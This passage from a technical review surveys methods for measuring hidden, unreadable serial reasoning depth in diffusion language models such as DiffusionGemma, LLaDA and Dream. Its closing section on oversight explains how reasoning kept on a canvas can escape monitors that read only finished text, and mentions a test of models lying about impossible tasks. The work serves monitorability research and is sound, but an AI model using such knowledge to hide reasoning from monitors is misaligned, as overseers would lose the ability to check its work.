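Engels and colleagues also saw runs in which the model did not correct itself. It sometimes locked in an early answer and the words around it before completing the reasoning, often when a different answer would have required moving the rest of the text.

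In the "Gold" task, the model writes "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. For example, a sequence in which each term is the sum of the two before it might begin 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, which the model should write as 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, 34. To calculate 21, the model has to add 8 and 13, so it needs the 3 that is missing from its response.

In some of the runs where the replacement failed, "Gold" rose only to second or third place in the predictions. The researchers suspect the same kind of lock-in as in the square-number task.

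In successful runs, the 3 appeared first and "Gold" replaced it later. This suggests that the model used the 3, but it might have worked out 21 inside a single pass, without the visible 3. Nobody removed the 3 to check. An experimenter could delete it from the canvas and the vector as soon as it appears, then see whether the model still gets 21.

Even if the model did use it, this example adds only a little hidden depth. "Gold" always stands for 3, so a reader who knows the instruction can recover the missing digit.

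### Probing for correctness

Chiu and Liu (2026) tested whether the states inside LLaDA and Dream predict the correctness of the finished response. Their paper, *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, is from the student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 meeting.

They ran each model for 128 steps and saved the states of every layer at seven of them, from step 0 to step 127. At each of these steps, they divided the response into four regions, averaged the states within each region, and trained a linear probe for every layer and region. The tasks were writing data in JSON, GSM8K math problems, short programs from the MBPP benchmark, and multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge.

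The table gives each probe's AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct response above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The comparison probe reads only the prompt, through the autoregressive model Qwen2.5, and predicts whether the diffusion model will succeed.

| Task | Qwen2.5, prompt only | LLaDA, step 0 | LLaDA, best step | Dream, step 0 | Dream, best step |
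|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| MBPP | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

At step 0 the probes already did much better than chance, but on most tasks they did no better than the probe on Qwen2.5. The early signal therefore seems to reflect how hard the prompt is. A test on JSON problems supports this. For each problem, Chiu and Liu used the probe at step 1 to choose the most promising of five random seeds, then completed only that run. This did not improve the results, so the probe could not distinguish good runs from bad runs of the same problem.

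The AUC then rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on the math, programming and science tasks, and by less on JSON. Controls make it unlikely that chance or response length explains the rise. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.58. When correct and incorrect responses had matching lengths, the AUC fell by at most 0.09, and on MBPP it did not fall.

But the rise may occur because LLaDA and Dream commit tokens as they go, so the late states come from a canvas that contains nearly all of the written solution. A probe on those states can pick up signs of a mistake in the text, just as a reader could. Chiu and Liu concede that they cannot separate computation specific to diffusion from the effects of repeated refinement in general. Correctness is also a property of the whole response, so even a perfect probe for it would not reveal how many dependent steps the model took.

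The best layer for such a probe can also change during a run. In LLaDA it was usually one of layers 22–28. In Dream on the JSON task, it moved from layers 17–23 to layers 4–7 as denoising went on. An experimenter who follows only one layer could mistake such a shift for a value appearing or disappearing.

The step at which a value becomes readable is also a poor guide, on its own, to serial depth. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to track when topic, sentiment and style emerge. These autoencoders break internal states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In MDLM, a masked model with 124 million parameters, the topic features completed half of their growth within the first 2 percent of denoising, while the sentiment features needed 23 percent. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter. Choosing a sentiment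 doesn't require a longer chain of reasoning than choosing a topic, so a value can become readable late for reasons unrelated to serial work. Probe experiments therefore need a matched control without a chain, just as accuracy experiments do.

### Why a readable value may not be a used one

A probe that decodes every digit of a chain correctly would not prove that the model relies on those digits, because a state can contain information that later layers don't use. For example, suppose the prompt's table sends 4 to 7. The network may attach the 7 to every mention of 4 as it processes the table, and a probe would find it there. But the model might still get its final answer by merging tables in pairs, without using the 7 by itself.

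Failing to decode a value is weak evidence that the value is absent. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a model can depend on information that never ranks among the top tokens in the logit lens, and that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

To find out whether a model uses a value, the experimenter has to change it. In activation patching, the experimenter copies a state from one run into another and observes the effect on the output. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which patching changed the behavior of latent-reasoning models in the expected way, but they list patching across denoising steps in DiffusionGemma as an open problem.

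Lookup chains suit this test well, because the two runs can use different tables. Suppose run A should end at 8 and run B at 5. After step 2, run B has reached the digit 7, and the experimenter copies its canvas and self-conditioning vectors into run A. In run A's table, the remaining lookups lead from 7 to 2. The final answer then indicates what the copied state contained:

| Run A's final answer | Likely explanation |
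|---|---|
| 2 | The state carried the intermediate digit 7, and run A continued the chain with its own table |
| 5 | The state already contained run B's final answer |
| 8 | Run A ignored the copied state or started the chain again |

Run A can start again from its own prompt, which still contains the original starting digit, so the experimenter should allow only as many further steps as an uninterrupted run would have had. The experimenter can copy states after step 1, step 2 and so on to find out how far the chain has advanced by each step. This would measure effective latent serial depth more directly than a curve of accuracy against steps, but it only works if the copied state contains the relevant digit and the model can continue from it.

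### Restricting the self-conditioning vectors

Patching replaces a state, while restriction removes part of it. Engels and colleagues reduced the information in DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors by keeping only the leading tokens. The restricted vectors are

S′ = softmax(f(ℓ / τ)) · W_E

The function f leaves the logits of the chosen tokens alone and gives every other token the same logit:

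c = ln(R / (V − m))

V is the vocabulary size, m is the number of tokens kept, and R is the sum of the exponentials of the discarded logits. With this value of c, the kept tokens have the same probabilities as before, and the discarded tokens share the remaining probability equally.

Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "dog" 0.3, and other tokens the remaining 0.1. If the experimenter keeps only the top token, "cat" stays at 0.6 and the other 0.4 is spread evenly over about 262,000 tokens, so "dog" falls to about 0.0000015. The vector still contains the top token and its probability, but no longer shows that "dog" was the main alternative.

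The researchers used two rules to choose which tokens to keep. The top-k rule keeps the k most probable tokens at each position. The threshold rule keeps every token with a probability of at least p. With p = 0.03, it keeps at most 33 tokens, since 34 would have a total probability above 1. If no token reaches the threshold, the vector becomes an average over the whole vocabulary and carries no prediction.

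They applied the restriction at every step and position, and tested the model on programming, competition math and graduate-level science questions. Keeping eight tokens, or all those above 0.03, matched the unrestricted model's performance, but keeping only one token lowered it. The eight-token and threshold results support the claim that the states between steps are readable. Treating those states as readable reduces DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth from 28.6 to 1.1 times that of its parent.

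The drop when only one token is kept may overstate how much the model depends on the others. DiffusionGemma never received vectors with an even spread of unlikely tokens during training, so the unfamiliar input alone could disrupt it. Engels and colleagues mention two alternatives they did not try: giving the discarded tokens zero probability, or spreading the remaining probability according to how often words occur in ordinary text.

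The benchmarks also let the model write out its reasoning over as many canvases as it needed. Most of the dependent steps could therefore pass through finished text, which the restriction does not affect. The researchers list as an open question whether the restriction fails on particular problems.

Restricting the vectors tests whether a hidden chain can pass through readable tokens, but it doesn't measure the chain's length. A model that performs well under the restriction could still be running a long chain. One token from a vocabulary of about 262,000 carries up to 18 bits, so even with k = 1, a canvas of 256 positions can pass on up to 4,608 bits per step. A decimal digit takes about 3.3 bits. A model could follow a lookup chain through 48 passes with one token per position, and each digit would be readable in the intermediate states but absent from the response.

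### Cutting the connection between steps

To measure the length of a chain, the experimenter needs to cut the connection between passes completely. The experimenter can do this by setting the self-conditioning vectors to zero and replacing every canvas token with a random one, so that the next pass receives nothing computed in earlier passes. Zeroing the vectors alone is not enough, because accepted tokens still pass through the canvas.

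Cutting the connection after every step gives a baseline, the accuracy of a single pass. Cutting it only once, at a chosen step, can show how much progress the model loses. Suppose a model normally reaches the end of a lookup chain after six passes. If a cut after the fourth pass delays the answer by four passes, those four passes accumulated work that the model had to repeat. If the cut delays the answer by only one pass, the earlier passes contributed little. The temperature should stay constant in this test, because otherwise the model would restart at a lower temperature than it started with.

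Zero vectors are at least a normal input for DiffusionGemma, because every canvas starts with them. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the fine-tuning toolkit that Google released with the model also sets the vectors to zero in half of the training examples. Zero vectors may still be unusual at a late step, when the canvas is nearly finished.

Results from other models suggest that removing the vectors can hurt performance even on tasks without any chain. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) presents a masked model with self-conditioning, and removing this feature raised the model's perplexity from 69.0 to 214.0 on text with half its tokens masked. The paper's explanation is that the previous predictions give each position information about its likely neighbors, which makes the predictions more consistent. Cutting the connection in a lookup task could therefore hurt performance because the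 model loses coordination between positions, not depth. The matched control should undergo the same cuts.

Models that pass richer states between steps are harder to restrict in this way. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) describes diffusion models that carry the final layer's state directly into the next step, without first turning it into token probabilities. One of them solves 91.0 percent of hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 58.4 percent for Duo, a model that passes only tokens. This suggests that the extra channel is useful, although Sudoku answers display all the digits and the gain need not come from a longer hidden chain. Such a model has no ready-made list of tokens to shorten, so the experimenter would first have to project the state onto the vocabulary, which might lose some information.

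### Top-1 restriction with a gentler sampler

The August 2026 experiments returned to the failure with one token. When the researchers repeated the restriction, they saw that the model often fell into a loop, repeating the same token without ever reaching an answer. They then changed three settings of the sampler:

| Setting | Default | Gentler sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of steps | 48 | 96 |
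| Temperature | 0.8 falling to 0.4 | 1.0 falling to 0.5 |
| Entropy limit for accepting tokens | 0.1 | 0.02 |

With the new settings, the loops mostly disappeared, and the model kept most of its performance with only the top token in each vector. The researchers concluded that the sampler had caused most of the earlier drop.

The loops support that conclusion. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes the same failure in a version of the model from before reinforcement learning, running with unrestricted vectors and the default limit of 48 steps. The model would begin a sensible line of reasoning, then fall into repetition. Its entropy also collapsed, and the sampler stopped early because the model appeared certain. Sampling too quickly can therefore cause loops even when no information is lost between steps.

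However, the gentler sampler also has twice as many steps, which may have made up for the narrower channel. Suppose the model must test whether "cat" or "dog" fits the rest of a sentence. It might test both in a single pass if the vector carries both words, but if the vector carries only the more likely word, the model may have to test "cat", reject it, and test "dog" in the next pass. The restricted model would reach the same answer but need more steps.

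Part of the increase was probably needed just to fill the canvas. In the earlier example of five positions with entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.90, the sampler accepts four candidates under the default limit of 0.1 but only two under a limit of 0.02. With more steps, the temperature also falls less at each step.

In the technical report's tests with early stopping off and the temperature fixed at 1, the released model's average score on science and programming questions rose steadily up to 48 steps, then improved much less. The version before reinforcement learning kept improving up to 192 steps. Running 96 steps is therefore unlikely to help the released model much when its vectors are intact, but a model with restricted vectors may behave differently.

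A comparison of four conditions would help to settle this. The experimenter keeps the gentler temperatures and entropy limit throughout, and varies only the vectors and the number of steps:

| | 48 steps | 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full vectors | A | B |
| Top token only | C | D |

If A, B, C and D are the four accuracies, the amount by which extra steps help the restricted model more than the full one is

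(D − C) − (B − A)

In a hypothetical example, extra steps raise accuracy from 80 to 81 percent with the full vectors and from 60 to 78 percent with the restricted ones. The gain is 18 − 1 = 17 percentage points larger with the restricted vectors, which would suggest that the extra steps compensate for the missing information. A difference near zero would suggest that the temperature or the entropy limit prevented the loops.

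A large difference could also arise because the restricted model loops more often at 48 steps, so the experimenter should count loops separately and repeat the comparison on lookup chains and matched controls. If the restricted model needs more steps only on the chains, and the shortfall grows with chain length, the discarded tokens were probably speeding up the serial work.

Recording how many steps each run uses would also help, because with early stopping a higher maximum does not necessarily mean more passes. If the gentler runs also finish in fewer than 48 steps, they used none of the extra passes the larger budget allows, although that budget still makes the temperature fall more slowly.

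### Injecting and removing candidates

Average benchmark scores can hide individual cases where the lower-ranked tokens matter. The August researchers looked for such cases by changing the probabilities directly.

In the researchers' main test, DiffusionGemma picked a letter from A to W and wrote it, followed by the letter three places later in the alphabet. It usually answered "G, J". At an intermediate step, they added some probability to another letter at the first position, but not enough to overtake G. When that letter was H, the model's leading answer at the second position switched from J to K one step later. K is three places after H, so the model had applied the rule to a letter that was not its leading candidate.

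The same pattern held for other letters. When the researchers injected several letters together, the matching answers all gained probability more often than expected by chance. A vector containing several candidates can thus let the network process them in parallel, which a single token could not.

One plausible reason this task works is that the model represents the alphabet as points on a circle, so moving three places is a rotation by 3/26 of a full turn. Rotation is linear, so rotating a mixture of letters gives the same mixture of the rotated letters. The network could then shift all the candidates with one operation.

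The researchers found no significant effect when the model had to multiply a letter's number by three or take an absolute value. They also had difficulty finding other tasks with this kind of parallel computation. DiffusionGemma therefore seems to use mixtures only for certain simple operations among those they tried.

Injection shows what the model can do with a mixture that an experimenter created, but not whether it creates and uses such mixtures by itself. A second task provides some evidence that it does. When asked for a palindrome made of whole words, the model first favored "All leaves fall when leaves fall all". An alternative, "All for one and one for all", started with almost no probability, became more probable over several steps, and replaced it. When the researchers removed the alternative's tokens from the distribution while it was still less probable, the switch did not happen.

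The future answer was thus present among the lower-ranked tokens before it became the top prediction, and the computation depended on it being there. Keeping only the top token would have removed it. But both phrases are ordinary text, and someone who reads the lower-ranked predictions can see that they were both candidates.

Neither test demonstrates a long chain of computation. Moving a letter three places is a single operation, and its effect appeared after one step. In the palindrome task, a phrase gained probability over several steps, but no result depended on a sequence of different intermediate ones. Holding several candidates at once makes the computation more parallel but doesn't lengthen the chain.

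The injection method could measure depth on a longer task. Suppose a model does two lookups per pass in a chain of six. If the experimenter changes the intermediate digit after the first pass, the final answer should change two passes later. If the experimenter changes it after the second pass, the answer should change one pass later. Changing the leftover digit after the model has finished the chain should have no effect on the answer. The delay would show how many passes of dependent work remained. This method requires a digit that the experimenter can find in the vectors, and a model that merges tables in pairs may not have one.

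### Restricting work within a pass

The tests above limit what passes from one step to the next. Masked positions also exchange information within a single pass, which can raise accuracy without lengthening the chain between steps. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (He, Welleck and Fried, 2026) measured how much this exchange contributes.

When the sampler fills a position in an ordinary masked model, that position can use the internal states of all the positions that stay masked. The researchers call these positions latent tokens. They trained a second model in which each masked position can use only itself and the committed tokens.

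Both models commit one token per step, so they take the same number of steps and neither makes factorization errors. The table gives their accuracy when the sampler chooses the most confident position first.

| Task | With latent tokens | Without latent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Zebra puzzles | 96.9% | 71.5% |

In a Zebra puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to match people with attributes. The model without latent tokens processed only about half as many tokens in total, because it could skip the masked positions it wasn't filling. Two diffusion models can therefore differ in accuracy even when they make the same number of passes.

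The two models were trained separately, which could account for some of the difference. He and colleagues avoided this problem with a third design, in which a masked position can use other masked positions only if they come before it in the input. By rearranging the input, they could give one trained model any number of latent tokens. Accuracy generally rose with the number of latent tokens, but not strongly for a model trained directly on Sudoku puzzles. In a similar model trained on web text, more latent tokens reduced the perplexity of the generated text from about 48 to 40, close to the 36.5 of an ordinary masked model.

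They also tested whether the benefit comes just from having more positions to compute with. They added latent tokens to models that write 36-by-36 Sudoku grids from left to right. Adding more of these positions improved the grids when the positions were trained to predict their own future tokens, but made the grids worse when the models were trained only to predict the next token. The positions evidently need to carry useful predictions about other parts of the answer.

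On a lookup task with a one-token answer, the spare canvas positions are latent tokens. They can help within a pass, and in DiffusionGemma they can also carry results from one pass to the next.

An experimenter could separate the two effects by resetting the spare positions between passes in some runs and blocking attention between canvas positions in others. Resetting stops the spare positions from carrying results forward but still lets positions exchange information within a pass. Blocking attention removes both kinds of help, because the answer position can no longer use the spare ones. If both changes reduce accuracy on long chains about equally, and neither affects the matched control, the model is probably storing intermediate results in the spare positions between passes. If only blocking reduces accuracy, the spare positions probably help through computation within a pass.

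## From accuracy curves to an estimate of depth

An experimenter can estimate depth by finding the longest chain that a model solves at each step budget and measuring how much longer that chain gets as the budget grows. The estimator below combines the earlier methods in this way, because a sweep over step budgets gives only accuracies and a convergence step gives only a number of passes. It is a proposal that nobody has tested yet.

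### The longest chain solved at each budget

Let K(T) be the greatest task depth that a model solves with T denoising steps. Raw accuracy is a poor standard for "solves", because a guess is right more often on some tasks than on others. Skill corrects for this:

skill = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the model's accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing, so skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. With ten possible answers, a skill of 0.5 corresponds to an accuracy of 55 percent. K(T) is the greatest depth for which skill is at least 0.5 at that depth and every smaller depth.

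K(1) measures what the model can do in one denoising pass after reading the prompt. K(12) is a fair measure of DiffusionGemma in ordinary use, since its sampler usually stops after about 12 steps. The plateau is the value at which K stops rising as the model gets more steps. K can fall at large step budgets. In the LLaDA sweeps by Yang and colleagues, two of the three decoding rules often worked best with half as many steps as positions. The experimenter should therefore report the decoding rule along with the plateau.

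The closest precedent for K(1) comes from autoregressive models. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many planning steps such models can do in one forward pass. The prompt describes a graph with several equally long branches leading out from a center, and names the node at the end of one branch. The model has to name the first node on that branch. The branches look alike near the center, so the model has to trace the right one along its whole length. A small transformer trained from scratch managed three planning steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five, and GPT-5.4 managed seven when the prompt included solved examples.

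Xu and colleagues counted a depth as within reach if the model beat guessing at a significance level of 0.00001 for at least one number of branches. That standard suits testing whether a model can plan at all at a given depth. A fixed skill level is better for comparing step budgets, because with enough questions a model can pass a significance test with only a tiny advantage over guessing.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) shows what K(T) looks like in a model that does use its passes. It tests a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly before answering questions about routes through a graph. The model solved questions of up to eight hops once it had at least as many passes as hops, so K(T) equaled T over that range. The match is exact because a mask lets information travel only one hop per pass. On another task, the boundary was gradual. With enough passes, accuracy stayed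 above 90 percent up to a depth of 14, although training had covered depths only up to 8. An experimenter could first test the estimator on a model like this to check that it recovers a known depth.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The prompt contains a starting digit and 16 tables, each mapping the ten digits to the same ten digits in a random order. The model must respond with only the digit reached after the first k tables. A model that follows every table but the last has only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, so partial progress does not raise its score.

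| Condition | K | Rounds if solved in order | Rounds if solved in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 steps | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 48 steps | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 48 steps, only the top token in each self-conditioning vector | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A model that combines the starting digit and the tables in pairs takes two rounds to do three lookups. In the first round, it looks up the starting digit in the first table and merges the second and third tables. In the second round, it looks up the result in the merged table. In general, k lookups take log₂(k + 1) rounds, rounded up.

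The extra steps therefore added two rounds of serial work if the model solves the chain in order, but only one if it works in pairs. The estimate of effective latent serial depth is five rounds in the first case and three in the second. The difference is much larger on longer chains. If K had risen from 3 to 31, the gain would be 28 rounds in order and three in pairs. Both figures belong in the result unless the experimenter knows which method the model uses.

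The restriction to one token also removes one of the two rounds the model had gained if it does the lookups in order, but none if it works in pairs, because four lookups then need as many rounds as five. Three rounds in pairs would be enough for seven lookups, though, so a model that works in pairs and stops at five must be limited by something else, such as space for the merged tables.

Under either method, the gain is small for the number of passes. If each pass could do three lookups and give its result to the next, two passes would reach six lookups, but this model reaches only five with 48 passes. Some of the three lookups in K(1) may happen in the pass that processes the prompt. If two of them do, and each denoising pass adds one, five lookups would take three denoising passes.

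The convergence step gives an upper bound on the number of passes that contribute to an answer. Suppose that, with a budget of 12 steps, the answer to a five-lookup question typically settles at step 7. Then at most seven passes contributed to it, and at least two must have, because K(1) is only 3. Running the test with budgets of two to seven steps would narrow this range, since the smallest budget at which K reaches 5 is the number of passes needed.

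### Hidden and unreadable depth

K(T) estimates hidden depth because the response contains none of the intermediate digits. The experimenter can test how much of the hidden chain is also unreadable by restricting the vectors.

| Result | Hidden depth | Longest unreadable stretch |
|---|---|---|
| K stays at K(1) at every budget | What fits in one pass | The same |
| K rises, and keeping only the top token does not lower it | K(T) lookups in order, or fewer rounds in pairs | Probably K(1), if the top tokens are legible |
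| K rises, but falls back to K(1) with only the top token | As above | Between K(1) and K(T) |
| K rises, and accuracy on the matched control rises equally | No evidence of more than K(1) | No evidence of more than K(1) |

A fall back to K(1) does not prove that the chain is opaque, because the model may be using several candidates that a person could read, as it did with the letters in the alphabet experiment. Keeping eight tokens instead of one would test this. The matched control also has to survive the restriction. In the invented example, a chain of four lookups survives, and the longest unreadable stretch in the five-lookup chain is between three and five lookups.

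The architecture sets an upper limit on what a trained model can do, while K is closer to a lower limit, since a better prompt might reveal more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems with high serial depth but low opaque serial depth. A model would come close to this if its K rose with the budget and its intermediate results all passed through legible tokens.

### Errors that raise the estimate

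Shortcuts are the most common way to overestimate depth, and one appears in a demonstration from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. The developers asked DiffusionGemma to write 20 binary digits, starting with 0 and 1. Each further digit is 0 if the two before it are equal and 1 if they differ. The model took seven steps, but only four when the developers supplied 20 digits in the prompt and asked it to apply the same rule to those. The report attributes the difference to sequential dependence.

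However, a sequence that starts with 0 and 1 repeats 0, 1, 1 under this rule. Once the model has found the pattern, it can copy it across the canvas without following the chain. The demonstration also has just one example of each task, and every digit stays in the response. It is consistent with dependent digits taking longer, but reading it as a chain of 18 dependent steps would overestimate the depth.

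Xu and colleagues removed a similar shortcut from their graphs by leaving out branches with only two nodes. In those branches, the answer is the node listed right next to the target, so a model can copy it without planning.

Choosing the best result also inflates K. If an experimenter tries ten prompts and reports the one with the highest K, part of that prompt's lead will be due to luck. The experimenter should choose the prompt using one set of questions and measure K on another.

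An underestimate of K(1), by contrast, inflates the gain from extra steps. A model may fail at one step because it has not yet fixed the answer's position or the response's length. DiffusionGemma is at some risk of this failure. Its supervised training covered every noise level, including nearly pure noise, but its reinforcement learning started from responses that the model had generated with a high maximum number of steps, so it may have had little training in finishing in one. If the model also fails the matched control at one step, K(1) is not evidence about its depth.

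### Errors that lower the estimate

A model can fail a task that it has enough depth to solve. In the technical report's Sudoku test, DiffusionGemma solved none of the puzzles before fine-tuning, and 84.4 percent after fine-tuning about 8 million of its 25 billion parameters. The original score of zero was partly a failure to follow instructions. In the report's printed example, the prompt asked for only the finished grid, but the model began to build an incorrect grid in its thinking and never gave a final response. A better prompt might have recovered some of the difference.

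Letting the model write out the chain checks whether it can do the task at all. Xu and colleagues found that, after only 20 training updates, models trained to write down each step solved graphs that needed 20 planning steps, so the task itself was not too hard for them. If DiffusionGemma could not complete a lookup chain even while writing every digit, its K on that task would measure how well it understood the prompt rather than its depth.

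A model can also perform worse at step counts it never trained on. The version of DiffusionGemma from before reinforcement learning fell into loops at 48 steps, so its K might have risen sharply between 48 and 192 steps simply because the loops stopped. An experimenter could mistake that rise for serial work. The loops should be visible in the matched control too.

Early lock-in is another cause, since a model that settles on a guess early may not use the remaining passes. The experimenter can measure K again while preventing the sampler from accepting the answer until late in the run, as Yeom and colleagues did with LLaDA and Dream. If K rises, the first measurement missed some of the depth because of lock-in.

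Fine-tuning on the task can also fail if the training problems require too many steps. When Xu and colleagues trained language models directly on problems with six, seven or eight planning steps, the models never did better than guessing. Models trained on five-step problems learned a method that worked on problems of up to eight steps. The models trained on longer problems never learned this method because the training gave no credit for partial progress. An experimenter should therefore fine-tune on short chains and test on longer ones.

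Wrong answers also give evidence about depth. When Xu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models beyond the depth they could handle, most errors were nodes on the correct branch, so the models had started to trace the branch but stopped too soon. In the table task, a model that often gives the fifth digit when asked for the sixth is probably following the chain and running out of depth, because a model that was guessing would give the fifth no more often than any other wrong digit.

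### How many questions to ask

To compare two accuracies, a₁ and a₂, the number of questions needed in each condition is approximately

n = 7.84 · [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Accuracies compared | Questions in each condition |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
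| 50% and 55% | 1,561 |

Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time at a depth of five and 50 percent at six. With 385 questions at each depth, an experimenter can usually show that the longer chain is harder. Showing that K is 5 requires about 780 questions at each depth, because each accuracy is only 5 points from the 55 percent threshold.

Comparing step budgets takes fewer questions, because the experimenter can ask the same ones at each budget. If going from 1 step to 12 turns 15 percent of the answers from wrong to right and 5 percent from right to wrong, the net gain is 10 percentage points, and about 150 questions are enough to detect it. Running each question with several random seeds reduces the noise from the sampler, but it is not a substitute for more questions.

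A full sweep of 16 depths and seven budgets involves 112 comparisons, and at the 5 percent level five or six would look significant by chance alone. The much stricter level that Xu and colleagues used avoids this but requires more than three times as many questions.

### Training that changes how a model uses its steps

K depends on a model's trained weights, so it can change even when the architecture stays the same. Xu and colleagues' small transformer never got past three planning steps when trained on problems of a single depth, and adding layers or attention heads did not help. They cite earlier work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems handled at least 15 steps in one pass.

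Researchers have also trained diffusion language models to make better use of their steps. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models*, treat every denoising step as an action and use reinforcement learning to improve the whole sequence, with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. They also give LLaDA a small extra module that learns which positions to fill first.

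| Benchmark | LLaDA | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, math | 78.3% | 88.1% | 9.8 |
| MATH, harder math | 38.9% | 44.6% | 5.7 |
| MBPP, programming | 40.2% | 51.6% | 11.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 39.6% | 59.1% | 19.5 |

Both models filled 256 positions one token at a time, in 256 steps. They made the same number of passes, so the gains came from what the passes did and in what order.

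In a separate test with 64 steps, Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of order by freezing LLaDA's weights and training only the module that chooses positions. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47.3 to 69.2 percent, compared with 81.1 percent when they trained everything together. So a better order can help even if the network itself has not improved. But with four tokens per step, the module may also have learned which tokens are safe to write together, so not all of the 22-point gain can be counted as evidence of longer chains.

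Their Sudoku results are more suggestive. They trained SEDD, a diffusion model with about 400 million parameters, on 4×4 puzzles. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model filled in easy and hard cells at about the same time. After reinforcement learning, it first filled in the cells that follow directly from the given digits, and left those that depend on other blanks until later. Rewarding correct answers was enough to produce this order, in which later steps build on earlier ones. The resulting model solved 96.2 percent of the puzzles, compared with 79.4 percent for a version trained on worked solutions.

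Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, argue that rewarding only the final answer often leaves the intermediate steps unused. The model fills them with repetitive text and settles the answer at the end. Their method adds a reward for useful intermediate steps:

process reward = accuracy from the canvas at step t − accuracy from a blank canvas

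If a model reaches the correct answer 70 percent of the time from a half-completed canvas and 50 percent from a blank one, the reward is 0.2. The method adds this reward only to responses that already score above average for their question, so a wrong answer cannot receive it.

The table compares LLaDA after reinforcement learning with and without the process reward, on a canvas of 256 positions.

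| Task | Final answer only | With process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 31.3% | 52.0% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | 12.9% | 20.3% |
| MATH | 37.2% | 40.0% |
| GSM8K | 79.8% | 82.2% |

The gains on math are small and less consistent. On canvases of 128 and 512 positions, the process reward lowered the MATH score by about one point.

The process reward also changed the point in the run at which the model could answer. Xie and colleagues stopped Countdown runs with 128 positions and 64 steps early and filled in all remaining positions in one pass. After step 24, accuracy was 2.0 percent with the process reward and 4.7 percent without it. After step 32, accuracy was 27.3 percent with the reward and 6.6 percent without it. A sweep over stopping points would therefore give very different curves for two models with the same architecture.

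The process reward formula could also measure how much the first t steps contribute to the answer on a lookup chain. In Xie and colleagues' tasks, the canvas contains written reasoning, so the reward mainly reflects the value of that text. They also added 64 masked positions when they completed a partial canvas, and some of the benefit could come from the extra space, so an experimenter should give both starting points the same amount.

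These two training methods could have opposite effects on hidden reasoning. Xie and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether a reader could reach the answer by following the written steps, and more outputs passed this test after training with the process reward. Huang and colleagues do not constrain the intermediate steps, and they consider it an advantage that the steps need not be grammatical. Neither group tested chains with a one-token answer, so their gains cannot be converted into values of K.

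Reinforcement learning led DiffusionGemma to use fewer steps. The number of tokens per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20, while the average score on science and programming questions rose by 10 points. Later fine-tuning can raise or lower the step count. The Sudoku training cut it by about three quarters, but training on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, raised it from 18.1 to 31.6 while accuracy rose by only one point. The extra steps evidently affected mostly the wording of the explanations, which became much closer to the reference texts.

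A value of K should therefore be reported with the model version, sampler, prompt and step budget that produced it. Sheffield and colleagues recommend something similar for NLS depth. They consider the maximum used in practice the most important figure, but would also like the usual range and the greatest depth at which the model still works well.

### Depth and oversight

For a monitor that reads only finished text, K indicates how much reasoning the model can do between one readable passage and the next. In the invented example, it can do five dependent lookups on a canvas without writing them down.

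Engels and colleagues used tests by Guan and colleagues to compare how well monitors can follow the reasoning of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. In some tests, the experimenters change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges from the response whether the change affected the model's reasoning. In others, every solution has to use one of a few known theorems, and the monitor looks for evidence of one in the reasoning. The two models scored about the same.

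Engels and colleagues tested the models on 12 datasets but could compare them on only six. On five of the others, at least one model did not respond enough to the changed prompt. The last one tests whether a model lies about completing an impossible task, and DiffusionGemma never lied. DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter than Gemma's on every test, which probably put it at a disadvantage, since longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

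The responses also ran over many canvases, which is a more serious limitation for questions about depth. In the technical report, DiffusionGemma's thinking-mode responses averaged about 4,000 tokens on seven benchmarks, or roughly 16 canvases. Between canvases the model has to write its reasoning out, just as Gemma does between tokens. The similar scores therefore show that the written reasoning is about equally informative in both models, but not how much a monitor would miss when all the reasoning takes place on one canvas. Engels and colleagues suggest new tests with fewer than 256 tokens of reasoning to measure this.

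Such tests could use the same step budgets as the depth estimate. If K rises and the monitor's score falls as the budget increases from 1 to 12 steps, the hidden chains are probably making the model harder to oversee. The experimenter could then also give the monitor the leading tokens from the intermediate steps. If its score recovers, the reasoning was missing from the response but readable in those tokens. Engels and colleagues think that access to these tokens might make diffusion models easier to monitor than autoregressive ones.
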